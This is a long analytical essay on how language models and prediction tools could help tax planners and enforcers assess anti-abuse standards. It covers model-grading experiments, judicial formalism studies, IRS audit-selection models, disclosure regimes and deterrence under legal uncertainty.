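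The expert's written analysis also changed the models' answers. Claude Sonnet 4 called 33 of the original strategies correct with the analysis, up from 22 without it. The increase could be reasonable, since the analysis explains how the provisions apply and so gives grounds for more confidence. But planners also supply analyses, and theirs always favour the structure. Gemini 2.5 Pro became more sceptical when given the analysis, though at least one of its objections arose because it lacked the background knowledge that an American parent company pays no tax on dividends from its wholly owned American subsidiary.

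The models agreed least with the experts about whole strategies that another model had invented. They graded a sample of the answers from o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the experts' scale from 0 to 3. The Spearman rank correlation with the experts' grades, which is 1 when two graders put everything in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated, was 0.48 for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.30 for Claude Sonnet 4. On the simpler job of grading a single filled-in step, o1's correlation was 0.89. Claude Sonnet 4 gave no strategy a 0 and graded half of them higher than the expert did.

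Even a checker this lenient would reduce the expert hours a planner has to pay for. Of 36 drafts from o1-preview, 11 worked on paper. Suppose o3 passes bad drafts as often as it called altered strategies viable (12 in 36), and good drafts as often as it called the originals viable without an analysis (35 in 36). It would pass about eight of the 25 bad drafts and nearly all the good ones. An expert who reads only the drafts that passed would need about 16 hours per working strategy instead of 29. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the checker, the figure is about 21 hours. These estimates are rough because a draft that fails by accident may be easier or harder to spot than one that an expert altered.

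The same results are less useful to an enforcer. As in the generation tests, only the authorities supplied counted, so a model could answer every question properly without considering whether anyone's economic position had changed. An enforcer would also ask the opposite question, whether a structure is abusive, and a model inclined to agree might also answer yes to that. Newer models may well have less of this bias, but the published figures only cover models up to 2025.

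### The formalist judge

Two experiments by Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran come closer to the work of a judge, although neither concerns tax. In *Judge AI* (2025), they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. They varied how sympathetically they portrayed the defendant and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision.

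Spamann and Klöhn (2016) had already run the experiment on 31 federal judges, in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*. The precedent was weak and had no detectable effect on them, but the rate at which they upheld the lower court differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. Their written reasons discussed precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's characteristics.

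GPT-4o did the reverse, following the precedent and disregarding sympathy, as law students in the same experiment had. Posner and Saran tried to prompt it into deciding more like a judge, for example by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule or by telling it outright to consider sympathy, but none of the prompts worked. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Claude drafted for Posner and Saran and they then edited, reports that the model would acknowledge the sympathetic facts but dismiss them as legally irrelevant.

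Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), compares decisions under a rule with decisions under a standard. It repeats an experiment from Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022), in which 61 federal judges each had 50 minutes to decide a car accident case. The judges had to choose which of two states' laws governed the dispute. In a Wyoming court, the rule was to apply the law of the place of the accident. In a South Dakota court, the standard was to apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the state where both parties lived.

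Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* reports that GPT-5 gave the formally correct answer every time under both the rule and the standard, while the judges gave it 52% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92%, o4-mini 79% and GPT-4.1 50%, so perfect formalism appears to be recent.

The scores of models and judges are harder to compare than they look. Judges followed the law somewhat more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment also could not separate the effect of the law's form from that of its content, according to *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, a French account of the follow-up. Some judges may simply prefer the law of the place of the accident. Judges, like models, can also be drawn to rules. Spamann and Klerman (2023),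 in a summary with the same title as their paper, report that judges who should have applied the standard tended to decide by the place-of-accident rule instead.

Consistency is very useful to an enforcer. If the IRS examines a company every year but the decision-maker applies the law correctly only half the time, the base-case structure is still worth $2.5m to the planner, even though it ought to fail. If every decision is correct, the structure is worth minus $4.5m, and a rational planner won't build it. A model whose decisions aren't affected by sympathy might also be unaffected by a famous name or a well-liked business.

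But anti-abuse standards exist to correct strict adherence to the letter of the law. A model that stopped at the literal terms of the code, as Liberty Global wanted the court to do, would approve Project Soy and every copy of it. Human judges' mistakes vary from judge to judge, but a consistent model repeats the same mistake, so every planner who learns of it can use it, and each keeps the full $9.5m unless a person reviews the decision.

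Posner and Saran see the judges' apparent weakness as a strength, because a judge can depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome. They also take GPT-4o's resemblance to law students as a sign that it judged worse than the professionals. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that Posner made the same point in an April 2026 lecture by asking his audience whether they would want law students to be judges.

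The objection is weaker for tax than it first appears. In these experiments, GPT-4o's formalism meant following precedent and disregarding legally irrelevant facts, not reading rules literally. In American tax law, the economic substance doctrine is itself binding authority, so a model that follows authority faithfully should look past a transaction's form, provided someone gives it the doctrine.

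Models are more likely to have trouble where legal authority doesn't settle the question. The South Dakota standard had an answer that researchers could mark as correct, and the materials supplied the facts, but nobody can mark in the same way an answer about whether R's 10% is "substantial". Posner still prefers that a person decide close calls: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

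Posner attributes the formalism to models' training on what he calls the "official story" of law, the reasoning that judges publish. Spamann and Klöhn's judges kept the defendant's characteristics out of their reasons, so a model trained on such opinions would have little chance to learn that those characteristics mattered. Tax judges may also omit what influenced them. If a judge first senses that a deal is artificial and then writes an opinion about profit ratios, a model will learn the ratios, and a planner can structure a deal to meet them. Posner also doubts that the reasons a model gives are what produced its answer. If he is right, it is hard to tell whether a model that rejects R's purchase has understood the deal or has only recognised a phrase it associates with tax shelters.

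### Hard questions, repeated and reworded

GPT-5's perfect consistency on a question with a textbook answer may not carry over to questions that divide lawyers. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) drew 500 hard questions from real cases. Each question gave the facts and both parties' arguments and asked which party should prevail. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 each sometimes changed its answer when given exactly the same question again, even with the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero.

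These models are now old, and people are not perfectly stable either. The psychologist Andy Wills notes that the order in which evidence arrives can sway even judges in criminal cases. An enforcer can also make a model's answers more consistent by asking it several times and taking the majority answer. If a model calls a structure abusive in 80% of independent runs, a majority of five runs will give that answer about 94% of the time. But if the structure is legitimate, taking the majority makes the wrong answer more likely.

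Rewording a question is a harsher test of a model than repeating it. *Prompting from the bench* (2025), which concerns the ordinary meaning of words in legal texts, concludes that training on vast amounts of text does not sufficiently prepare models to analyse it. In an earlier study it cites, models used documents from past cases to explain legal terms about as well as human experts. However, that study did not check whether the explanations stayed consistent when the prompts changed, and the models only had to extract interpretations that courts had already given. Judges have begun to use models on such questions. A federal appellate judge asked one whether "landscaping" in an insurance policy covered an in-ground trampoline, according to the University of Chicago Law School, although the point did not decide the case.

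A model should change its answer when the legal test changes, but not when an examiner writes "scheme" instead of "arrangement". The American test requires "a substantial purpose" apart from tax, while the treaty test depends on whether a benefit was "one of the principal purposes". R's purchase could pass the first and fail the second, since a company can want both a ship and a tax saving. The results of Blair-Stanek and colleagues are modest evidence that models respond to a change in the test, because every model they tested accepted more under the "viable" wording than under the stricter "correct" wording. They did not test whether models ignore changes of wording that leave the test the same.

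The choice of model also matters. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, which discusses how models treat broken contracts, Rizner argues that choosing a model is now an exercise of legal judgment. He works for a legal software company, but the spread from 50% to 100% in Posner and Saran's experiment supports him. If a tax authority changed models from one year to the next, it might treat identical arrangements differently, and taxpayers would have good reason to complain.

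Models have improved at applying some legal standards. Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, built thousands of test items from American court opinions on fiduciary duty, the obligation to act in another person's interest. A model from 2020 got 27% right, worse than guessing, and OpenAI's latest model when the paper was written got 78%. That result is now mostly of historical interest. Fiduciary duty resembles an anti-abuse standard in one respect, since applying either requires looking past formal compliance to what somebody was really doing. But the items came from published opinions, where a judge had already sorted out the facts.

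No published study appears to have compared a language model's answers with the courts' decisions in a set of GAAR or economic substance cases, although companies sell advisers tools that predict tax outcomes. The closest tests are in LegalBench, a large collection of legal tests. Blair-Stanek and colleagues identify two tax tasks in it, one on reading statutes and one on outcomes in the Tax Court of Canada, but neither focuses on an anti-abuse standard.

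A direct test would need court decisions issued after the model's training ended, so that the model could not repeat memorized outcomes. It should supply the evidence as the parties presented it, because a judge's summary of the facts often gives away the result. It would also need matched pairs, such as R's purchase with and without the seller's email, and odd-looking arrangements that courts have upheld, such as the one in *Summa Holdings*. Without those, a model that called everything abusive would score well on the abusive cases, and an enforcer who relied on it would spend time fighting legitimate taxpayers.

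## Finding the abusive cases among all the returns

Even an enforcer that judges economic substance perfectly can't catch abuse on a return it never examines. T's return shows a $50m gain and a $50m loss on an asset held through a trust. An investor who really lost $50m on one holding, and sold it in the same year as a profitable one, would file nearly the same figures. The facts that distinguish the two, such as who originally paid for the asset and why T joined the trust, are in documents that the IRS sees only if it asks for them. A return shows amounts but not purposes, so selecting returns to examine has to start from the amounts.

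### What the selection models read

The IRS has scored individual returns by computer since 1969. Its original formula, the Discriminant Index Function, relies on a research programme in which examiners check a representative sample of returns. It gives high scores to new returns that resemble the ones with errors. Newer models learn from the current year's returns alone, with no record of which ones had errors. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the IRS's watchdog, has reviewed three such projects, covering individuals, mid-sized corporations and large partnerships.

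TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) describes how the models for individuals and corporations learn the usual relationships between the lines of a return. The model computes an expected amount for each line and compares it with what the taxpayer reported. The bigger the gap, the higher the risk score. Suppose landlords with $300,000 of rent typically deduct about $40,000 for repairs. One who deducts $250,000 has a gap of $210,000 and gets a higher risk score. The partnership model also looks for outliers, and specialists tell its developers which kinds of transactions they consider risky.

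People still make the final choice. The model for individual returns only picks issues within returns that the 1969 formula has already selected, and the examiner may ignore those issues. The staff who screen the corporate returns never see the scores.

A gap between expected and reported amounts shows that a return is unusual, which is a poor indicator of abuse. T's $50m loss would probably stand out, but so would the honest investor's. R's share in the ship might not stand out at all, since any owner of a leased ship reports rent and depreciation in roughly those proportions. And if a structure becomes popular, the returns that use it also affect the amounts the model predicts. The older approach instead learns from errors that examiners have already found, so its training data contains nothing resembling a new structure.

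### Five hundred examinations

Suppose 500 of 100,000 returns contain an abusive structure, and the enforcer has the staff to examine 500 returns. A random selection would include two or three abusive returns. Now suppose a detector flags 90% of the abusive returns and 5% of the legitimate ones. It would flag 450 abusive returns and 4,975 legitimate ones. If the enforcer examined 500 of the flagged returns at random, about 41 would be abusive and the other 459 would be legitimate.

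Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.5% shortens the list to about 948 returns and raises the number of abusive returns caught to about 237. The last column of the table gives the planner's expected value at the resulting chance of examination, p, with T's other figures kept at the base case.

| Abusive returns | False-positive rate | Returns flagged | Abusive cases found in 500 examinations | Share of all abusive returns | Planner's expected value |
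|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5% | 5,425 | 41 | 8% | $8.57m |
| 500 | 0.5% | 948 | 237 | 47% | $4.18m |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 1,395 | 323 | 32% | $5.89m |

So even a detector far better than any an agency is known to have leaves T with an expected $4.18m. For 500 examinations to reach T's break-even point of about 85%, the detector would have to flag no more than about one legitimate return in 1,200. The enforcer could instead reach that point with nearly 900 examinations using the 0.5% detector, or about 5,100 using the 5% detector.

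In the third row, the number of abusive returns doubles because schemes are easier to invent. The enforcer finds more of them, and the share of its examinations that succeed rises from 47% to 65%. An agency that measured itself by that share would think it was doing better, even though each planner is less likely to be caught than before.

The random draw makes these figures pessimistic, because a real enforcer starts at the top of a ranking. *A network and machine learning approach to detect Value Added Tax fraud* (2021) shows how much ranking can help. Each month, the Bulgarian tax agency marked 15,000 returns as high-risk, narrowed them to 500 audits and found about 100 taxpayers involved in fraud. The researchers' algorithm ranked taxpayers by how likely they were to enter the agency's list of risky taxpayers for the first time. Of the top 50, 40 entered the list. The top 500 included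 a little over 120 who did, and extending the ranking to 2,000 names added only about 20 more. But predicting who will enter the agency's list is a weaker test than predicting proven fraud, and fake invoices leave traces in trading networks that a properly documented trust does not.

The best measurement of how much machine learning improves audit selection comes from Italy. In *Refining public policies with machine learning*, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues used about 19 million returns from sole proprietors and nearly 258,000 audits. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict how much evasion an audit would detect. If the agency had skipped the 10% of audits that the model ranked lowest, it would have detected only 3.1% less evasion.

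It is harder to know what the agency would have found by auditing other people, because nobody knows the true position of an unaudited taxpayer. The agency has five years to open an audit, so Battaglini and colleagues used returns that it passed over at first and audited later. Replacing the worst tenth of audits with the most promising of these would have raised detected evasion by 39% and the amount taxpayers repaid by 29%. If the replacements were only as good as an average audit, detected evasion would have risen by 6.5%. The 39% figure assumes that the later audits are a fair guide to the unaudited returns. As support, the researchers show that the two groups of audits had similar results.

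If the full 39% gain carried over to T's case, p would rise from 10% to 13.9% and the structure would still be worth $7.94m. The full gain probably would not carry over. An Italian audit of a sole proprietor usually takes two to five months and ends with an amount of undeclared tax, which is a clear result to train a model on. Examinations of large partnerships can take years, and whether a structure was abusive may stay in dispute until a court decides.

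### Making taxpayers supply the missing facts

Disclosure duties require people who know the facts of a transaction to report what the tax return leaves out. In the United States, a taxpayer who takes part in a reportable transaction must describe it on a form attached to the return, state the expected tax benefit and name the people who promoted it. Reportable transactions include listed transactions, deals with promises of secrecy or refundable fees, and those that produce large losses. Advisers must file their own reports and keep lists of clients.

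The rule on losses shows how disclosure can help a selection model. An individual who claims a loss of $2m or more in a single year generally has to report it, but the IRS exempts many losses on assets that the taxpayer bought for cash. The honest investor, who paid $55m for a holding, may well qualify for this exemption, but T does not, because T's basis came from F. The form therefore separates two returns with almost identical amounts.

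The British regime, DOTAS (disclosure of tax avoidance schemes), dates from 2004 and puts the main duty on promoters. A promoter must report a scheme within days of making it available. The tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), issues a reference number, which the promoter passes to clients to enter on their returns. HMRC can then identify every user from one report. The European Union's DAC6 directive of 2018 covers cross-border arrangements that show any of the listed warning signs, called hallmarks. Advisers generally have 30 days to report, and the member states share what they receive. Some hallmarks count only if a tax advantage is a main benefit of the arrangement, so an adviser has to judge its purpose before the authority does.

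If half of the 500 abusive returns carry a disclosure, as do 250 legitimate returns whose advisers were being careful, the enforcer can examine all 500 disclosures without using a model and find 250 abusive cases, slightly more than the 0.5% detector would have found. But every planner who did not disclose escapes examination. T's structure is worth minus $0.1m if T discloses, at the lower penalty for disclosed positions, and $9.5m if T does not.

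Lawmakers know about this incentive and penalize nondisclosure, but the American penalty is small for someone like T. Section 6707A of the tax code caps it at $100,000 for an individual, even for a listed transaction. A more serious consequence is that the IRS's usual three-year limit for assessing tax does not apply to an undisclosed listed transaction. Disclosure duties on promoters work better because a promoter with 50 clients has less to gain from any one of them, and any of the 50 might reveal the scheme.

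A company that designs a structure with its own model has no promoter, pays no unusual fee and needs no secrecy agreement with an outside adviser, so several of the usual warning signs are missing. Under both DOTAS and DAC6, the duty to report can then fall on the company itself, which has the most to lose from disclosure. The IRS can still list a structure once it learns of one, but listing has become slower. In 2022 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit set aside a listing notice in *Mann Construction* because the agency had issued it without public comment, the same fault that later invalidated the regulation in Liberty Global's case.

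### The IRS's record so far

The IRS now has many AI projects and fewer people to act on them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the IRS had 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, up from 10 on its first list in 2022. Some of the increase came from late reporting of older projects. Forty-three of the 126 uses dealt with tax compliance and fraud, and 18 of those were in operation. For more than a quarter of all the entries, the IRS did not explain how the project would benefit the agency.

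In the first five months of 2025, the IRS's research unit lost 63 employees who had worked on AI at least part of the time. The agency had not identified the skills it needed or made a plan to replace those employees, and GAO found that nobody was responsible for managing AI investments across the agency. IRS officials said they might never deploy one model for ranking returns because there may be no staff to conduct the audits. They also warned that fewer audits would leave less data for training later models. The IRS agreed to all eight of GAO's recommendations.

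The IRS also does not know how well its selection models work. TIGTA found in 2025 that the IRS tested the models before using them but had no adequate process for checking afterwards whether they worked better than the older methods. In a pilot, a new model for selecting individual returns brought in more tax per hour of examination, but more of the examinations ended without any change to the return. A model designed to find large amounts can produce this result, because a few big cases can bring in a lot of tax even if many of the other taxpayers examined are compliant. The IRS had not decided whether to use the new model.

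Large partnerships are the clearest test because planners can use them to pass income and losses through many layers of owners. TIGTA's *The IRS Has Yet to Develop a Successful Strategy* (2026) reports that the number of partnerships with at least $10m in assets grew from 140,577 in tax year 2011 to 334,686 in 2023. The examination rate fell from 2.7% to less than 0.1%. These figures imply roughly 3,800 examinations for 2011 and fewer than 340 for 2023, although the IRS could still open more for the later year. If T's chance of examination were 0.1%, the expected repayment and penalty on a $10m saving would be about $11,000, far less than the cost of setting up the trusts. An abusive partnership should face a higher chance than the average one, but only if the IRS is effective at selecting which returns to examine.

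The IRS used an AI model to help choose 2021 partnership returns:

| Stage | Returns |
|---|---|
| Returns the model analysed | 282,884 |
| Largest partnerships identified | 1,617 |
| Sent to human screeners | 150 |
| Chosen for examination, including related partnerships | 82 |
| Closed by the end of 2025 | 36 |
| Closed with no change to the return | 33 |

A no-change rate of 92% is almost exactly what the 5% detector produced in the invented example, and it is far above the 47% for all partnership examinations of 2021 returns. It is too early to conclude that the model made selection worse, because examinations that find nothing tend to close sooner, as TIGTA noted in its earlier review. If all 43 examinations still open ended in an adjustment, the no-change rate would fall to about 42%. "No change" can also mean that the examiners missed a problem. These partnerships have more than $10bn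 in assets on average, and the IRS has had trouble tracing transactions through their layers of partners.

The IRS also ran the model only once, which left out 2,204 returns filed after February 2023. It wanted to give its staff time to work before the three-year limit expired, and it generally does not open an examination with less than 12 months left. TIGTA said this gives partnerships a chance to avoid a layer of review. The IRS has agreed to run the model several times a year.

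A second project shows that detecting suspicious returns does not always lead to examining them. In October 2023 the IRS wrote to 483 large partnerships whose balance sheets contained an unexplained discrepancy. Finding these discrepancies required no advanced model, because one year's closing totals should match the next year's opening totals. 163 partnerships never replied, and 182 sent answers that the IRS rejected. The IRS examined none of these 345, because two rounds of review had used up the available time and it wanted its staff for other work. The unit responsible for partnerships then lost more than a fifth of its 1,079 employees during 2025. Yet a study that the IRS took part in found that examining complex partnerships returned $20 for every dollar spent.

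Britain, by contrast, plans to add staff. In its Spring Statement of March 2025, the government raised its target to 5,500 additional compliance staff at HMRC, which already matches returns against bank, property and other records in a system called Connect. Only some of the recruits will work on avoidance, but extra examiners can make a large difference when the detector flags few legitimate returns. In the invented example with 0.5% false positives, doubling the examinations to 1,000 would cover every flagged return, raise p to 90% and give T's structure an expected loss. With 5% false positives, the same increase would raise p only from 8% to 17%.

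### Measured effects on avoidance

China provides the closest thing to a test of whether a digital tax authority reduces avoidance. Between 2013 and 2016, the government introduced Golden Tax III, a national system that uses big data and cloud computing to collect taxes. Su (2025), in *Tax administration digitization and corporate tax avoidance*, studied 2,032 listed companies from 2010 to 2020. The rollout happened in stages, so Su could compare the change in avoidance at companies the system already covered with the change at companies it did not yet cover. Avoidance fell at the companies it covered.

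This is a reasonable design, but China was also replacing its business tax with value added tax in stages over much of the same period, and after 2016 no companies outside the system remained for comparison. *The impact of big data tax administration on corporate ESG* (Luo and Xu, 2024) also found less avoidance, along with less green innovation, but it studied the same reform, so its result is only partly independent. Golden Tax III also predates capable language models. It is evidence that better records and data matching can discourage avoidance, but it provides little evidence of whether a machine can assess purpose.

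The effects of an audit seem to outlast it. The IRS does not reveal whom it audits, so *Understanding Corporate Tax Audits* (2024) used language processing to find audits in companies' public disclosures. Avoidance fell on average, and the effect tended to persist after the audit ended. *Which tax audits should be increased?* (Spinelli, Berta and Santoro, 2025) matched audited taxpayers in Italy with similar unaudited ones and found that audits improved reporting in the short run, almost entirely because the audited taxpayers claimed lower costs. Neither study's audited group was chosen at random, so some of the improvement may have other causes. But if the effect is real, catching T once is worth more than $10m to the treasury, because it also makes T less likely to try another structure.

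In *Two Birds with One Stone*, Liu and Wang link companies' use of AI to lower taxes. They measured AI use by counting how often 73 AI-related terms appeared in the annual reports of 4,144 Chinese companies from 2007 to 2023. They measured avoidance as the statutory tax rate minus the rate a company actually paid, a gap that averaged about two percentage points. A one-standard-deviation increase in their AI index was associated with a gap 0.43 percentage points wider. They describe this as causal evidence and support it with several statistical checks.

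The measure of avoidance is the main problem. China lets companies deduct up to twice what they spend on qualifying research. A company with a profit of 100m yuan and research costs of 10m gets an extra deduction of up to 10m, which saves it up to 2.5m yuan at the standard 25% rate. Its gap can therefore reach 2.5 points, more than the sample average, even though it has done what the government wanted. Liu and Wang find that AI investment lowers tax partly through research spending and innovation. Counting words in annual reports also captures how much companies talk about AI, and doesn't show whether the tax department used any.

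Krupa and colleagues measured AI use more directly, by how much US companies outside the technology sector invested in staff with AI skills between 2010 and 2018. Companies that invested more planned their taxes more effectively, especially if they were complex or their tax departments had higher standing. The researchers attribute this to better internal information, such as forecasts of customer demand, which lets managers fit tax planning to the real business. The study again covers an earlier generation of AI, and the association could also reflect better management in general. But if the researchers' explanation is right, much of the benefit came from transactions that the companies had commercial reasons to make. A selection model would probably not flag these transactions, and an examiner who did look would have trouble showing that they lacked substance.

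## What happens when both sides can predict where the line falls

A vague standard deters planners partly because nobody knows exactly where a court will draw the line. R's purchase of a share in the ship might survive a challenge, but R's directors may still decide against it, because losing would cost R the whole tax saving plus a penalty. Software that predicts court decisions removes some of this doubt, and both planners and the tax authority can use it.

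### Predictors built from old cases

The tax research service Blue J started out selling predictions of this kind and turned to language models only in 2023, according to UNSW BusinessThink. Its co-founder, the law professor Benjamin Alarie, proposed in *Turning Standards into Rules Part 1* (2018) that a program find hidden patterns in the facts and outcomes of past cases and use them to predict the outcomes of new ones. Many tax questions have only two possible answers, such as whether a worker is an employee or an independent contractor. Alarie's system picks one and gives its confidence as a percentage.

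*Using Machine Learning to Crack the Tax Code* (Alarie and Griffin, 2022) describes how the company builds a predictor. It picks a question that depends on several interacting factors and has no clear rule. Legal researchers read the decisions on that question and turn the facts of each into structured data. Data scientists then train several models on most of the cases and test them on the rest. When a later court decision differs from the chosen model's prediction, the staff work out whether the decision is an outlier or a change in the law, and add it to the data.

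Alarie and Griffin report that Blue J's models agree with the courts 94.7% of the time on average, and at least 90% of the time on each American tax issue the company covers. A Blue J column in Tax Notes gives 97% for worker classification, but that figure covers the entire database, which presumably includes the cases the model learned from. *Determining Worker Type from Legal Text Data Using Machine Learning* reports 91.5% for a separate research model of the same question. Alarie told a conference in 2025 that he had published predictions for a set of pending cases and that "we didn't get any wrong". The Blue J figures all come from the company, and nobody independent appears to have checked them.

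High agreement can also be easy to achieve when most rulings go the same way. In one of Alarie and Griffin's examples, a taxpayer earns income and assigns it to a related taxpayer. Where the income came from services, only 5.8% of rulings accepted the assignment, so a program that always predicted a loss for the taxpayer would agree with 94.2% of them. Worker classification is a fairer test. The Department of Labor's *Decisional Shortcuts and Selection Effects* (2020) examined 747 federal court opinions and found that judges ruled the worker a contractor in 38% of them, so always giving the same answer would fall far short of 90% agreement. Blue J's columns have also covered the economic substance doctrine, but Alarie and Griffin give no separate accuracy figure for it.

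A planner can use a predictor to test changes before making them. In January 2020 Uber changed its contracts so that drivers could set their own fares and deal directly with passengers. According to Blue J's model, a driver who took full advantage of this became 23% more likely to count as a contractor for federal tax purposes. Guaranteed minimum pay and expenses lowered the likelihood by 16%, and a healthcare stipend lowered it by another 32%. R's adviser could test the ship deal the same way, varying the holding period or the resale terms until the odds looked acceptable. But Alarie and Griffin also found that contracts and other paperwork tend to influence courts less than what the parties actually did. So the planner may have to change the deal itself, which costs more than rewriting the paperwork.

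### From a vague law to a precise instruction

Casey and Niblett (2017), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, think prediction will change the form of law altogether. Lawmakers would state only their goals, and machines would translate these into a simple command, called a micro-directive, for every possible situation. Casey and Niblett argue that micro-directives would combine the benefits of rules and standards without the drawbacks of either.

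Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* makes a similar argument using the example of Montana, which once replaced its numerical speed limit with a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. The state's supreme court struck the law down because it did not give drivers enough notice of what they had to do. An app that predicted the reasonable speed for the road, the weather and the time of day would have given them that notice. On this view, better prediction removes much of the uncertainty that Kaplow counted against standards, which makes them more attractive relative to rules.

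A tax version might tell R to hold the ship for at least five years and accept no promise about the resale price. At present, though, R would get this advice from a private tool, and neither the IRS nor a court has to follow it. If the state issued the instruction and was bound by it, R would be safe, but the standard would have become a very large set of rules. A planner could submit a thousand versions of a structure and build the permitted version that saved the most tax.

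Translating a standard into code can also change its meaning. Sheppard (2021), in *The Reasonableness Machine*, considers how a machine might apply the negligence test of what a reasonably prudent person would do. He argues that people automating a standard will be tempted by readings that resemble formulas, such as treating average conduct as reasonable, because these are cheaper to build. In tax, the obvious formula is the ratio of expected profit to expected tax benefit, which a program can calculate more easily than it can establish R's purpose. If an authority settled on a fixed percentage, R would know how much profit its forecast had to show.

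### How much doubt deters

In the 1980s John Calfee and Richard Craswell worked out how uncertainty about a legal standard affects people who have to comply with it. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper that preceded their article *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986), use a railway whose trains throw sparks onto neighbouring fields. Let x be the fire risk the railway chooses, B(x) its benefit from taking that risk, L(x) the expected damage to the fields, and F(x) the probability that a court will set the permitted risk below x. The railway expects to gain

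B(x) − F(x)·L(x)

Uncertainty affects the railway's choice in two opposite ways. The railway might escape liability even if it takes too much risk, which encourages it to take more. But taking slightly less risk improves its chance of paying nothing, which encourages it to be more careful than the law is meant to require. Either effect can be larger, so an uncertain standard can deter too little or too much.

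The tax version needs only a few assumptions. A planner chooses how aggressive to be, x, and saves x in tax. The enforcer examines every return. If a court strikes the structure down, the planner repays the saving with a 40% penalty, a total of 1.4x. The line is probably somewhere near 10, and the planner's expected value is

V(x) = x − 1.4x·Φ((x − 10)/σ)

Φ is the normal distribution function, which here gives the probability that the line is below x. The planner's uncertainty about the line is σ, meaning that the line has about a two-in-three chance of falling within σ of 10. The table shows the x that maximizes V for different values of σ.

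| Doubt about the line, σ | Best choice of x | Chance of losing | Planner's expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.9 | 2% | 8.7 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 16% | 5.4 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 26% | 4.3 |
| 10 | 7.8 | 41% | 3.3 |
| 20 | 10.4 | 51% | 3.0 |

A predictor that cuts σ from 3 to 0.5 moves the planner from 7.0 to 8.9, much closer to the line, and raises the planner's expected value by 3.3, at the treasury's expense. The bottom rows show Calfee and Craswell's other effect. When the law is so vague that caution barely improves the odds, the planner has little reason to be cautious, and at σ = 20 the best choice is past the line. In this example, vagueness restrains the planner most when σ is four or five.

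In *Probabilistic Compliance*, Raskolnikov (2017) defines compliance as the probability that a position will succeed, and finds that greater certainty generally increases both compliance and private gains. In the table, too, the planner claims more tax savings and loses in court less often as σ falls from 3 to 0.5. The treasury's extra loss therefore comes mostly from positions a court would uphold. The planner who stopped at 7.0 was paying tax that, on average, the law did not require.

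Some evidence suggests that real companies behave this way. Daugherty, Stomberg and Williams (2024) find that more regulatory guidance on tax is associated with more investment in foreign tax planning. Baker and Raskolnikov (2017), in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, note that large, well-advised companies lobby for clarity even when the clear rule is less favourable to them. In a summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they explain that uncertainty about the law or the facts hurts a company when a bigger departure from the law makes enforcement more likely. Such a company would pay for a good predictor.

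The result also depends on how much a losing planner has to repay. In the example, the planner loses the entire saving, as happens when a transaction lacks economic substance. In a dispute over prices charged between companies in the same group, a court might instead take back only the part of the saving beyond the line, again with a 40% penalty. The planner's best choice would then fall from 11.7 at σ = 3 to 10.3 at σ = 0.5, so better prediction would bring the planner closer to the line. Calfee and Craswell show that, under this kind of remedy, people who are unsure where a correctly placed standard falls always go too far.

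Lawmakers could respond to better prediction by making the standard stricter. If they moved the line from 10 to about 8, a planner with σ = 0.5 would choose 7.0 again. But lawmakers can't adjust a word like "substantial" that precisely, and a stricter test would also catch some of the investments that Congress wanted to encourage.

None of this matters much if the enforcer rarely examines returns. With a 10% chance of examination, the expected cost of losing falls to a tenth, and V(x) is never less than 0.86x. A planner who shelters a total tax bill of 20 can expect to keep 17.2, whatever σ is, while staying on the safe side of the line is never worth more than 10. To restore the incentives in the table through penalties alone, the losing planner would have to repay 14 times the saving. Raskolnikov supports multiplying sanctions to make up for uncertain detection, though not for uncertain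 law. However, a multiplier of that size is hard to imagine in a tax code.

However, better prediction makes examination more effective. With the same tax bill of 20 and σ = 3, the planner shelters the whole bill unless the enforcer examines at least 47% of such returns. With σ = 0.5, examining about 40% is enough to prevent this, because stopping just short of the line is a better alternative than it was at σ = 3.

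### The enforcer's predictor

An enforcer can use the same tool to choose which cases to fight. Suppose it has found 200 questionable structures but has enough lawyers to challenge only 100. It would win 90% of the time against half the structures and 50% against the other half. If it chose cases at random, it would win about 70. A predictor that could tell the two groups apart would raise that to 90.

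Counting only the 20 extra wins understates the predictor's effect on planners. When the tax authority chooses cases at random, a planner with one of the weaker structures has a 50% chance of being challenged and a 90% chance of losing if challenged. The overall chance of losing is therefore 45%, well below the base case's break-even point of about 68%. With the predictor, the authority challenges all the weaker structures, which raises that overall chance to 90%, so these planners should give up. But planners with the stronger structures, half of which would have failed in court, now face no challenge.

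That creates a problem when planners can predict as well. In the example with σ = 3, if the enforcer challenges a structure only when it has a better than even chance of winning, the planner can stop at 10 and keep all of it, compared with an expected 5.4 when the enforcer challenged everything. If the enforcer lowered its threshold to a 20% chance of winning, the planner would stop at about 7.5, which is still more than 5.4. To avoid giving planners a range they can use without being challenged, the enforcer has to bring some cases that it will probably lose, or prevent planners from learning its threshold.

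Prediction can also help honest taxpayers. A small company making a real investment may give up a deduction it is entitled to because it can't afford a legal opinion. If only large companies have predictors, they will choose 8.9 in the example while the small company stays at 7.0. A tax authority could reduce this inequality by publishing its own predictor, but planners would use it too.

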